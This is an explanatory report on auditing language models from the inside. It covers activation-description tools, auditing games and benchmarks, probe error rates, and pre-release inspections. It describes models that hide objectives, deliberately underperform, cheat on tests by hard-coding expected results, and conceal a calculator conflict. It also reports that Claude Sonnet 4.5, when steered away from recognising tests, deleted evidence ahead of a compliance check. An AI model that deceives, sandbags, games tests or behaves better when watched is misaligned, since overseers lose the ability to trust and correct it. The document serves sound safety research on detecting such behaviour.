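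The researchers used the method on an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English requests in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the language long before the model wrote anything in it, and suggested that the model treated the user as someone whose first language was really Russian. The researchers guessed that some fine-tuning examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and found such examples when they searched the training data. The deepest step of the inspection had led them to a problem in the training data, which is what the first step examines.

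In another case, the researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and an attribution analysis supported this. References to deception appeared only at the answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive.

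Descriptions often contain false details. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description may include a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore rely more on general themes and on claims that recur at several neighbouring points in the text.

The training goal causes a deeper problem, because a description can be good enough to rebuild an activation without explaining it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar tool whose descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Its developer took this mainly as a sign that the training worked, not that the descriptions were good. A describer might also just restate the nearby text, which *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls the usual objection to such methods.

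Researchers can get around that objection by training a model to conceal a secret word that appears nowhere in the prompt. Descriptions of such models' activations sometimes contain the word. Describers can also compare two versions of a model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied one to the difference in activations between a word-hiding model and its original, and recovered the word for most of the models tested. A describer trained on the original can usually still describe a lightly fine-tuned copy, which helps auditors because they often receive a fine-tuned copy of a known model.

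More training doesn't always make a describer more useful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that longer training kept improving the reconstructions while some kinds of useful information became rarer in the descriptions. They suggest that details that help rebuild the activation can displace details that help an auditor. Further training also didn't make the descriptions better at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, perhaps because activations contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

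Describing every token of a long conversation also takes too much compute. Averaging the activations over a passage takes less, but whether it works depends on how long the signal lasts. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, the signal for a secret word appeared mainly at the start of an answer and faded as the averaged passage grew. Signs that the model had invented a record became clearer with longer passages, until the passage extended beyond the invented part. An inspector should therefore look at single tokens where an answer begins, and average over longer stretches where the logs or the reasoning text already suggest a problem.

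## How much internal inspection has added to testing

A tool that reads a model's activations nearly always produces something that looks informative. To find out whether it helps, researchers need a known fault, so they train one into a model and see whether inspectors can find it. They call such a model a model organism, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. These experiments are most useful when some inspectors get internal access, others don't, and everything else stays the same.

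### Games with human inspectors

In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published the best-known experiment of this kind, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They had trained a language model to exploit flaws in the scoring system that rewards a model during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found the hidden objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts.

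Four teams are too few for this result to establish much, though it is often cited in favour of internal access. If one team was going to fail regardless of access, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without access. The successful teams also received both the training documents and the activations. Someone who finds a description of the fault in the documents has used outside-the-box access and may never need the activations.

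Inspectors did poorly in a second game. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests, and a team of inspectors tried to identify which. The inspectors classified one of the five correctly using prompts and probes, and two when they could also fine-tune the models. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer restored the full performance of every underperforming model, but it also improved some of the others, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been deliberately underperforming.

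### AuditBench

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent, which can start each attempt with no memory of earlier ones. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

The agent investigated 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic employees. The researchers made four versions for each behaviour. They planted the behaviour by training the model on either example conversations or invented documents that described it, and they also trained the model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

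In each run the agent could chat with the model and use at most one additional tool. It then made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent made 16 attempts at each model with each tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best three tools needed no access to the model's internals:

- Text completion, in which the model continues a piece of raw text outside the chat format, raised success to 58.0%.
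- User sampling, in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own, raised it to 53.2%.
- Prefilling, in which the tester writes the first words of the model's answer, raised it to 51.6%.

In all three cases a helper model wrote a large and varied set of prompts. When the agent had to write its own, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, so most of the gain seems to have come from the number and variety of prompts.

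The five internal tools had mixed results. On models trained on documents with the weaker method of preventing confession, they raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on conversations with the same method, the rate stayed at about 34%. On models with the stronger method, the agent's success rate was three to four percentage points lower with an internal tool than without one.

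The comparison was somewhat unfair to the internal tools. Three of the five, including the sparse autoencoder, read activations from a fixed set of 50 general prompts, whereas the agent could tell the helper model what to look for. An inspector with real white-box access would choose inputs to test a specific suspicion. However, the best black-box tools need more than a chat window, because they rely on writing the start of the model's answer or switching off the chat format, which ordinary users usually can't do. An outside tester should ask the developer for both abilities, which are much easier to grant than access to activations.

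Internal tools helped expose the behaviour of some models, but not all. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when someone discussed a specific law. Using chat alone, the agent found this in one run out of 16. With a sparse autoencoder, it found features related to AI governance and criticism of government, asked about them, and succeeded in eight runs. It succeeded in 14 with a tool that describes activations in words, and in 15 with prefilling by the helper model. No internal tool helped with the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers. User sampling exposed that model in 15 runs out of 16, because it kept generating users who said they worked at Anthropic.

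Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can reveal good evidence without improving the agent's answer, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

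A misleading tool can be worse than no tool. When the researchers steered models toward honesty, the models often confessed to things they had not done. The agent followed up these false confessions, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. A stronger agent might ignore more of them, and the researchers expect the gap to narrow as agents improve.

### Pando and the elicitation confounder

An inspector who reads a model's activations and then correctly describes its hidden rule may have learned the rule from the activations, but might have learned it just as well by asking the model a better question. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this the elicitation confounder. Researchers who don't control for it can credit an internal tool with information they could have obtained without looking inside the model.

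They controlled for it by deciding in advance how well each model would explain itself. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2, a small open Google model with two billion weights, to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. The rule determined whether to buy a car, choose a film, or violate a safety policy. Each input listed ten facts, and the rule used one to four of them. For example, a model might violate the policy only if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

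The models fell into three equal groups:

- Models in the first group learned only to answer yes or no.
- Models in the second group also learned to give the true rule as their reason.
- Models in the third group learned to give a false reason based on entirely different facts, such as the user's trust score.

An AI agent saw ten randomly chosen inputs with the model's answers. It could also receive one tool's output for those inputs. It wrote down what it thought the rule was, and a second AI model applied that rule to 90 new inputs. Accuracy is the share of those 90 predictions that matched the model's actual answers.

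#### The limit on what a tool can add

The researchers proved a limit on how much any internal tool can improve such predictions. Let D be the ten examples, V the model's explanation if it gives one, W the tool's output, X a new input, and Y the model's answer to it. Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the information in brackets. Then:

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

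The last term, I, is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the model's answer for someone who already has the examples, the explanation and the new input. If the tool's output adds no information, I is zero and so is the largest possible gain. If I is 0.005 (in units based on natural logarithms), the square root of I/2 is 0.05, so the tool can add at most five percentage points. A gain of 20 points would require at least 16 times as much new information.

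If a model truthfully states the whole rule it follows when an inspector asks, the inspector can already predict its answers, and even a perfect view of its activations adds nothing to those predictions. An inspector should therefore question a model thoroughly before concluding that an internal tool found something questioning would have missed.

The limit applies to the best possible predictor, and no real inspector predicts that well. A tool can therefore help an inspector without adding information, by drawing attention to a pattern already visible in the examples.

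#### What the tools added

The table gives the average accuracy in per cent. Each figure has a margin of error of about two points.

| What the agent had besides the ten examples | No explanation trained | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching, a refined form of attribution | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
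| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing, which follows influence from feature to feature | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Logit lens, which turns intermediate activations into likely next words | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |

When models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked best. When they gave no explanation or a false one, the two attribution methods added about three to five points over the examples alone. The other tools made no reliable difference.

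Another result in the study suggests that even this gain did not come entirely from inside the models. The researchers wrote a simple program that found decision rules consistent with the ten examples and combined their votes on each new input. Without internal access or a language model, it scored 77.1% where there was no explanation and 78.5% where the explanation was false, matching relevance patching in the second case. The researchers built in the form the rule would take, an advantage real inspectors lack. But the program's score shows that the ten examples contained more information than the AI agent was using.

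Attribution was better at identifying which facts mattered than at recovering the whole rule. The researchers scored the facts the agent named from 0 to 100, deducting points for missing and wrong ones. When no explanation was provided, relevance patching raised this score from 61.6 to 78.4. Knowing the right facts didn't always lead to good predictions, because the agent also needed the thresholds. A rule with four facts has 16 paths, and ten examples can cover at most ten of them. On four-fact rules, every method's accuracy was between 57% and 61%, little better than always giving the more common answer.

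Attribution helped most when the agent had few examples. With only three examples, relevance patching led by about ten points. An inspector who can run a model only a few times therefore has more to gain from attribution than one who can run it thousands of times.

#### Why most tools did not help

Zhong and colleagues checked what the tools' scores depended on. In 80 of the car-buying models, whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule explained about 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but only about 2% of the variation in the logit lens's scores. Which fact it was explained 47% of the variation in the logit lens's scores, so they mostly reflected the input. A price in the prompt, for example, will leave traces in the activations whether or not the model uses it to decide.

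They also gave an AI coding agent about 25 hours to build something better. It tried 78 versions, and the best beat relevance patching by only one or two points.

Small models with tidy rules should be among the easiest targets for internal tools, so these weak results are a bad sign for harder cases. But the setup put the outside tester at a disadvantage by not letting them choose the questions. With ten facts, a tester needs only eleven queries to try one input and then change each fact in turn. Zhong and colleagues name this kind of adaptive questioning as a next step. It could reduce the advantage of attribution on short rules, because the tester would see which facts change the answer.

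### Biased medical models

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, planted faults that a medical model might pick up by accident. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, to each have one of three biases. Some favoured a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, some recommended more aggressive treatment for young patients, and some recommended lower doses for Asian patients. The researchers kept 163 models that showed their bias reliably for patients in the relevant group and much less often for other patients.

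An AI auditor read ten of a model's answers, could write new medical cases to test the model, and then described the bias it suspected. A separate model scored this description from 1 to 5. The auditor worked either without internal tools or with one of three: steering toward honesty, a sparse autoencoder, or the Jacobian lens, which shows the words that intermediate activations make the model more likely to produce.

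The benefit depended on the bias. For race, all three tools improved the average score. For age, steering lowered it by 0.21 points.

One model chose the lowest dose for a 35-year-old Asian man. The Jacobian lens showed "Asians" and "ethnicity" alongside "dosage", "minimal" and "smaller". This helped the auditor recognise that the model was underdosing Asian patients, and the auditor's average score rose from 3.44 to 4.44. In an age-biased model, steering produced an answer about lithium, a drug that wasn't in the case. The auditor suspected a bias toward prescribing lithium and never tested the patient's age, so the auditor's score fell from 3.11 to 1.00.

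The race-biased models were also the easiest to catch from outside. When they gave a biased answer, their reasoning text openly relied on the patient's race 79% of the time, while the age-biased models mentioned age as a reason only 9% of the time. So the internal tools helped most clearly with the bias that an inspector could usually have found by reading the reasoning.

The outside tests could also have been more thorough, since the auditor used an average of 3.4 of its 15 turns when it had no internal tools. An auditor that kept varying the patient's age, sex and race might have made up some of the difference. The elicitation confounder may therefore explain part of the gain on race too, although the experiment can't show how much.

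### Inspections of real models before release

Developers also look inside real models, where nobody knows the answer in advance. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an early and unusually detailed case from 2025. During training, the model's outputs had become more likely to mention that it was in a test, and it rarely misbehaved when they did. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model also recognised tests without mentioning them, and whether this made it behave better than it would in real use.

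Researchers compared the finished model's activations with those of an earlier checkpoint on scenarios meant to elicit misbehaviour. The features that had strengthened most included ones labelled "fake or suspicious content" and "machine-generated text". The researchers then steered the model away from these features and related directions, to make it respond as if the scenarios were real.

Without steering, the model misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios and mentioned a test in more than 80. Under steering it mentioned tests less often, and with some directions it began to misbehave. The highest rate of misbehaviour was 8% to 9%, while most directions gave 1% to 5% or none. The model never misbehaved when steered with the same strength along ten randomly chosen features, which makes it less likely that any strong disturbance would have caused misbehaviour.

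In one scenario, the model played a company's AI assistant that had been sharing the company's secret techniques with students. A compliance check was coming, and the model could delete the evidence unnoticed. Normally it refused, without mentioning a test. When researchers steered it toward treating the situation as a real conversation, it deleted the files. This suggests that the model had silently recognised the test, although the steering may have damaged its reasoning instead.

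By the rule of three, no failures in 100 tests gives an upper limit of about 3% on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. The steered rate of 8% to 9% is well above that limit, so the clean result may have depended on the model recognising the scenarios as artificial. But 8% is not a reliable estimate of the model's true rate of misbehaviour, because the scenarios were still invented and the researchers had chosen the steering strength to make its effects as visible as possible.

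The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios without steering, so the most effective steering undid most of Sonnet 4.5's improvement on them. Steering undid much less of the improvement in tests on sabotaging research. Without steering, Sonnet 4 misbehaved in more than 40% of those tests and Sonnet 4.5 in none, and steering raised Sonnet 4.5's rate to only a few per cent. In tests about financial crime, steering had no effect. Much of the improvement between the two models therefore seems to be genuine.

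Outside testing had already shown that the model talked about tests and behaved well when it did. Internal access let Anthropic change the model's recognition that it was being tested and measure the effect, even when the model didn't mention a test. Testers may not need internal access when a model writes that it is being tested, since Apollo Research and OpenAI found a similar effect in o3 by editing its reasoning text.

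#### Later models

Anthropic now regularly inspects its models' internals as part of its assessments. When Claude Opus 4.5 left out concerning information, Anthropic examined which features were active to investigate whether the model was being deceptive. For Opus 4.6, it added tools that describe activations in words and trace influence through the network.

Steering Opus 4.6 away from recognising tests made it somewhat more willing to follow harmful instructions from an operator and to help with misuse, but had little effect on other tests. Anthropic offers two explanations in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real life than it appears in tests. Or asking whether a request is a test may be part of how it spots misuse, in which case it would also do this with real users. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic could find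 out which is right fairly easily. The steering reduced the model's open statements about being tested more than its unspoken recognition of tests, so it did not fully recreate the conditions of real use.

With Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, inspection extended to training. *Section 4b*, part of an independent summary of Anthropic's system card for that model, reports that an automated system sampled training transcripts and looked for features related to deception, distress and cheating for reward. Another part of the summary, *White-Box Interpretability*, reports that steering the model toward positive emotions unexpectedly made destructive actions more common, and steering it toward negative emotions made them less common. A tester who only read conversations would have had little reason to look for this effect.

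Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has so far had only modest effects on the model's behaviour. With Opus 4.8, which mentioned tests more often than recent models, Anthropic relied on trial use inside the company and on test environments that it believed the model could not distinguish from real ones. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.8* doubts that this solves the underlying problem, because it amounts to relying less on the ordinary tests. The approach is still useful, and an outside tester can copy it without access to activations.

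Nobody has run these inspections as a controlled comparison. Anthropic's researchers chose which features to examine and how to steer, and no second team did the same work in the same time without internal access. But Anthropic has tested its overall audit on planted faults. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not wrongly accuse two harmless ones. None of the three had learned to hide the sabotage. In an earlier test, an agent that only held conversations with models found seven of ten planted behaviours, according to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*.

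### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

The experiments above are useful for real inspections only if planted faults are about as hard to find as accidental ones. Planted faults may well be easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that training a model on one narrow behaviour can leave a small, recognisable mark on its activations. An accidental fault could come from many parts of training and leave a more diffuse trace. If so, the experiments exaggerate how much internal tools help to find accidental faults.

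Planted faults can also be unusually hard to find. The models in AuditBench had learned to resist confessing, which a model with an accidental bias might never have learned to do. Taylor and colleagues point out that they trained underperformance directly into their models, so the models could underperform without reasoning about it in writing, where an inspector might catch it.

Planting a fault can also damage the model. Wang and colleagues re-examined 80 of Pando's models that had learned only to answer yes or no. The quality of their ordinary conversation had fallen to 86% of the original model's. Their reasoning text scored only 47% on a measure of how closely it resembled the original's. When someone asked one of these models to explain its decision, it wrote nothing. An outside tester therefore loses information that a working model would probably provide.

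Wang and colleagues retrained the 80 models on the same rules with a gentler method, which restored much of the general knowledge and conversational ability they had lost. The logit lens improved most on the models that recovered the most, so damage from the original training may partly explain its poor results in Pando.

How a behaviour is planted in a model can matter more than the choice of tool. In AuditBench, average success across all tools was 51.3% on the easiest class of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both classes had the same 14 behaviours. Wang and colleagues cite *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) as finding that such results depend strongly and unpredictably on the training method. Making models more realistic doesn't shift the results in a consistent direction either. In the medical study, the Jacobian lens revealed more in race-biased models with better medical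 knowledge, but less in gender-biased models with better conversational ability.

Natural faults would be better evidence, but few cases are documented. In one, a version of Opus 4.6 answered English requests in Russian, and descriptions of its activations helped lead researchers to faulty training examples. Anyone talking to the model could have noticed the symptom, so the internal tool helped explain a known fault. The finding that Sonnet 4.5 recognized tests without saying so is closer to a discovery made by internal inspection, although the model's remarks had prompted researchers to look.

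Developers could run a fairer experiment with faults they discovered only after release. They would give an old checkpoint to two teams that had never heard of the fault, allow both the same time and the same ability to question the model, and let only one team read its activations. They would also need to include models with no known fault to see how often each team raised a false alarm.

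## Checking and reporting a finding from the inside

A real inspection has no planted fault to compare a finding with, so the inspector has to test each finding before relying on it. A good first check is to repeat the analysis where it ought to fail, for example on a network with random weights. If the result is much the same, it can't be evidence of what the model learned.

### Pictures that do not depend on the model

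In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues applied this check to heatmaps that highlight which pixels influenced an image classifier. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrew the heatmap after each step. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise wrong answers, and compared their heatmaps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

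Plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on its way back through the network, failed. Its heatmap of a bird hardly changed even when every weight was random. The heatmap looked convincing because it traced the bird's outline, but an edge detector, which never uses the network, produced a very similar picture.

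Multiplying each input by its gradient, as in the loan example earlier, gave a mixed result. After the top layers were randomized, the signs of the scores no longer matched those from the original network, but people could still make out the object. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the background pixels have the value 0, so their scores are 0 whatever the gradients are, and the digit stands out even in an untrained network. An inspector should calculate how closely the two heatmaps agree, including their signs, because comparing them by eye can mislead.

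The outcome of this test also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with two objects each and a network trained to recognise only one of them. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the test. When a picture contains a single object, a faithful heatmap and an edge detector may highlight mostly the same pixels, so the original test can't easily distinguish them. Inspectors should therefore run the check on their own model and images instead of relying on a published list of good methods.

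A method that fails to show how a model works can still be useful for another purpose. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which explanations that only approximated a model helped people predict how its output would change with the input. A hospital could keep such a heatmap tool if its doctors made better decisions with it, but it couldn't cite the heatmaps as evidence of how the model works.

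Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on Pythia, a family of open language models, and on copies of Pythia with random weights. They had a language model label each feature, then measured how well each label identified the words that activated its feature. In many cases the labels scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models.

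One possible reason is that language has a lot of structure, which even a random network passes on. Features from the random copies tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range. A feature that responds to the same idea in many wordings is therefore better evidence of learning than a feature with a high label score.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder and left the language model intact. The randomised versions scored 0.87 for label accuracy, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a concept with a single feature. The closest results mostly came from a version whose directions had to stay near their random starting values, but this constraint was fairly loose. It allowed a direction of length 1 to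 gain a new component of length 0.6, which leaves room for real learning. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of the usual scores and not as a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

### Information that the model does not use

An accurate probe proves that the activations contain some information, but the model may never use it. In the nine-number credit scorer, for example, unit B responds to high income with few debts or missed payments, so a probe could use B's activation to identify well-off applicants. Changing the output step's weight on B from −0.8 to 0 would leave B's activations and the probe's accuracy the same, but B would no longer affect the score.

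The inspector can tell the two scorers apart by setting B's activation to 0 and running them again. For the applicant with a high income and no missed payments, the original scorer's estimated risk rises from 17% to 37%. The altered scorer gives 37% both times.

In a large model, the inspector also needs to try random directions for comparison, as Li and colleagues did. Even a precise edit needs this comparison. Korznikov and colleagues tried to change one fact about a city without changing the others, for instance by making the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. Randomised autoencoders scored 0.73 on this task and trained ones scored 0.72. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the inspector has found one of the model's own concepts.

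If removing the information doesn't change the model's behavior, the model may still use it, because another part of the network may hold a copy.

A probe that reads one model's activations can't show what another model relies on. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested deception probes on transcripts from Google's Gemini, but the activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed those transcripts. A probe for falsified claims scored 0.979, where guessing scores 0.5. This is a good result for a tool that reviews transcripts, but it doesn't show what happened inside Gemini.

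### Labels that fit only the chosen examples

To label each feature, Korznikov and colleagues gave a language model up to 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly and asked for a short description. They tested the description on 100 other passages, 50 that activated the feature at varying strengths and 50 randomly chosen ones that did not. A second copy of the language model had to predict from the description which passages activated the feature.

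This test exposes a label that is too narrow, such as "fraud" for the earlier example's feature, which also responds to banks. If only 20 of the 50 activating passages concern fraud and the other 30 concern ordinary banking, "fraud" gets those 30 wrong and scores 70%, while "banking" scores 100%.

However, the label "money" would also score 100% if none of the random passages mentioned money. To rule out that label, the inspector has to add near misses, such as passages about wages or prices that don't activate the feature. Heap and colleagues' results suggest another possibility, that the feature responds only to the word "bank". Passages about river banks, and passages about lenders that avoid the word, would show whether it does.

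An autoencoder can have so many features that some will also match the inspector's suspicion by chance. Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders for one small model had 73,728 features. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching by accident, about 74 would match. The inspector should therefore pick out a feature with one set of data and confirm it with another.

An inspector should name a deception probe for the kind of deception it detects, such as inventing a test result or leaving out a known risk. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that deception probes can pick up irrelevant patterns and flag honest replies as deceptive. The choice of instructions used to generate the training examples explained 70.6% of the variation in how well the probes worked. The best single probe improved the score by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type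 of deception improved it by 0.108. The researchers got the larger gain by picking probes after seeing the results, but their tests on artificial data suggested that someone who knows the type of deception in advance could achieve it too.

### Findings that questioning would have produced

An internal finding can be true even if the inspector could have reached it by asking better questions. Pando calls this the elicitation confounder. Measuring what the internal tool added requires a second inspector with the same transcripts, number of queries and total time, but no activations. If the first inspector spent 150 hours on activations and 50 on conversation, the second should get 200 hours for conversation. Both should be able to write the start of the model's answers, as in AuditBench.

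Probes have done well in one comparison of this kind. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested ways to catch AI agents sabotaging their tasks, with every method set to raise false alarms 1% of the time. The best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps that came after the sabotage began than a separate AI monitor, the agent monitoring itself, or the agent's own report. The largest gap over the AI monitor was 25 to 28 percentage points, on the large open model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B.

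This comparison is much better evidence than a probe's score alone because the false-alarm rates are equal. The probes learned from up to 152,980 examples and were still improving at that size, so an inspector who repeats the experiment should let the text monitor learn from those examples too. The probes also did far worse on the smallest model in each family, so inspectors should measure a probe's performance on the model they are inspecting.

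### When most alarms are false

Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive replies and raises a false alarm on 1% of honest ones. If one reply in 10,000 is deceptive, a million replies would produce these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive replies | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest replies | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are right, or 0.94%. The general formula is:

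P(deceptive | alarm) = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Here s is the share of deceptive replies the probe catches, f is its false-alarm rate, and b is the base rate, the share of all replies that are deceptive. When b is tiny, f matters far more than s. Even if the probe caught every deceptive reply (s = 1), only 0.99% of its alarms would be right. For half the alarms to be right, f would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500. By the rule of three, an inspector would need about 32,000 honest replies without a false alarm to demonstrate a rate that low.

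An alarm makes deception 94 times more likely than before, which is a reason to look further but not yet a finding. People would need 336 hours to check all the alarms at two minutes each. A second automatic check with the same error rates would leave 190 alarms, 90 of them correct, if its mistakes were independent of the first probe's. It would remove far fewer false alarms if both checks misread the same kind of honest reply, such as dialogue in a short story.

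The probe in this example is also better than some real ones. *AgentDecept* reports a probe for falsified claims that caught 56.8% of the transcripts with falsification when it was set to raise false alarms on 2% of neutral turns. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%, despite its score of 0.979. That score summarises performance over all possible thresholds, including many that would raise too many false alarms to be practical.

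These false-alarm rates apply to each turn. If errors were independent, a 1% rate would produce at least one false alarm in 18% of harmless 20-turn transcripts. Errors probably cluster in certain transcripts, which would lower that figure, but an inspector should still check whether an error rate refers to a turn, a reply or a whole conversation.

### What a clean inspection shows

How much a clean result means depends on how likely the inspection was to find a fault if there was one. Take an inspector who initially sees a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. The inspector uses a method that finds such objectives half the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance is:

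(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) = 5.3%

On the hardest class of models in AuditBench, agents succeeded 22% of the time. At that rate, a clean result would lower a 10% chance of a hidden objective only to 8%. Lowering it to 1 in 1,000 would require a method that finds about 99% of hidden objectives.

Neel Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, argues that no method is likely to reliably detect deception in systems far more intelligent than people. Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to think otherwise. He had accepted the argument that a deceptive AI system can say whatever people want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal processing. He now thinks this argument holds outside tests to a stricter standard than internal tools, which also make errors. An inspector who finds no sign of deception may have missed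 it, and nobody knows whether ruling it out would require understanding 90% of a model or 99.99%.

A reader of Nanda's essay suggested running only the part of a model that people understand. Another reader replied that, as far as they knew, existing explanations accounted for at most 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts researchers had studied. Nanda also doubted that a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction counts as understanding, because it can carry over information that the labels don't describe.

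Korznikov and colleagues found support for these doubts in tests on artificial data. They built activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others, and trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on them. All four reproduced 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. The features they missed were mostly the rare ones. A behaviour that a model shows only in unusual circumstances could easily depend on a rare feature, so an inspector who searches the dictionary and finds nothing has only weak evidence that the model has no such feature.

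Hendrycks and Hiscott are harsher in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), saying that years of trying to work out networks' internal mechanisms have failed to provide insight into how AI behaves. If they were right, a clean result would mean almost nothing. Their claim now seems too strong, given what Anthropic later learned by steering Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Anthropic's was a positive finding, and it doesn't make an inspection that finds nothing any more reassuring.

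A model can also cause audit methods to give misleading results, and a skilled person can hide some backdoors even from an inspector who has all the weights.

Nanda still supports looking inside models, but he recommends combining several imperfect methods whose mistakes have different causes. Three methods that each find half of all hidden objectives would together miss one in eight if they failed independently, and three clean results would lower the 10% chance of a hidden objective to 1.4%. Ten such methods would miss about 1 in 1,000. In practice their failures will overlap. Two probes trained on the same examples may miss the same kind of deception, in which case the second clean result adds nothing. A probe, an edit to the reasoning text and a search of the training records would probably share fewer failures.

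Google DeepMind's recent work reflects the same practical approach. In March 2025, its researchers announced that they were giving sparse autoencoders lower priority, according to AI Frontiers. In December, Nanda said in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that his team had given up trying to understand models completely. It now judges its methods by measurable tasks that stand in for a safety goal. One of Nanda's reasons was Anthropic's study of Sonnet 4.5, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods. He also told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that he had become "a big convert to probes" because they are simple and they work.

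Tasks with planted faults are useful to inspectors mainly because they produce a success rate, which is needed to calculate how strongly a clean result suggests that there is no fault. Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, so an inspector should repeat the calculation with a lower rate and check whether the conclusion still holds.

### What an inspection report should contain

No common set of rules governs outside evaluations of AI models, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), and evaluators may have conflicts of interest with the companies they assess. Readers therefore have to judge each report from what it discloses. The examples in this table come from an invented inspection of the model behind the financial assistant:

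| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The claim tested | "Version 4.2 conceals a product's known risks in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations." |
| The access held | Activations from three layers through the provider's interface for 15 working days, with no fine-tuning |
| What nobody examined | Earlier checkpoints, the filters, and conversations in languages other than English |
| The controls | The same analysis with random weights and random directions, and a second team that could only ask questions |
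| The error rates | The probe caught 41 of 50 planted cases and raised false alarms on 12 of 4,000 honest replies |
| The redactions | The provider's legal team removed two passages about training data, which readers would need to check the third conclusion |

A report should limit its claim to the settings and model version tested, because the result may not hold for others. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure results mean much outside the settings tested. Apollo Research notes that, until recently, outsiders often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Results from that checkpoint don't cover earlier versions that the company had already used internally.

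Error rates should come with the counts behind them. Catching 41 of 50 planted cases is a rate of 82%, but with so few cases the true rate could be from about 69% to 90%. The controls should include every analysis the inspectors tried, even those that found nothing, because one striking result from a hundred attempts may be luck.

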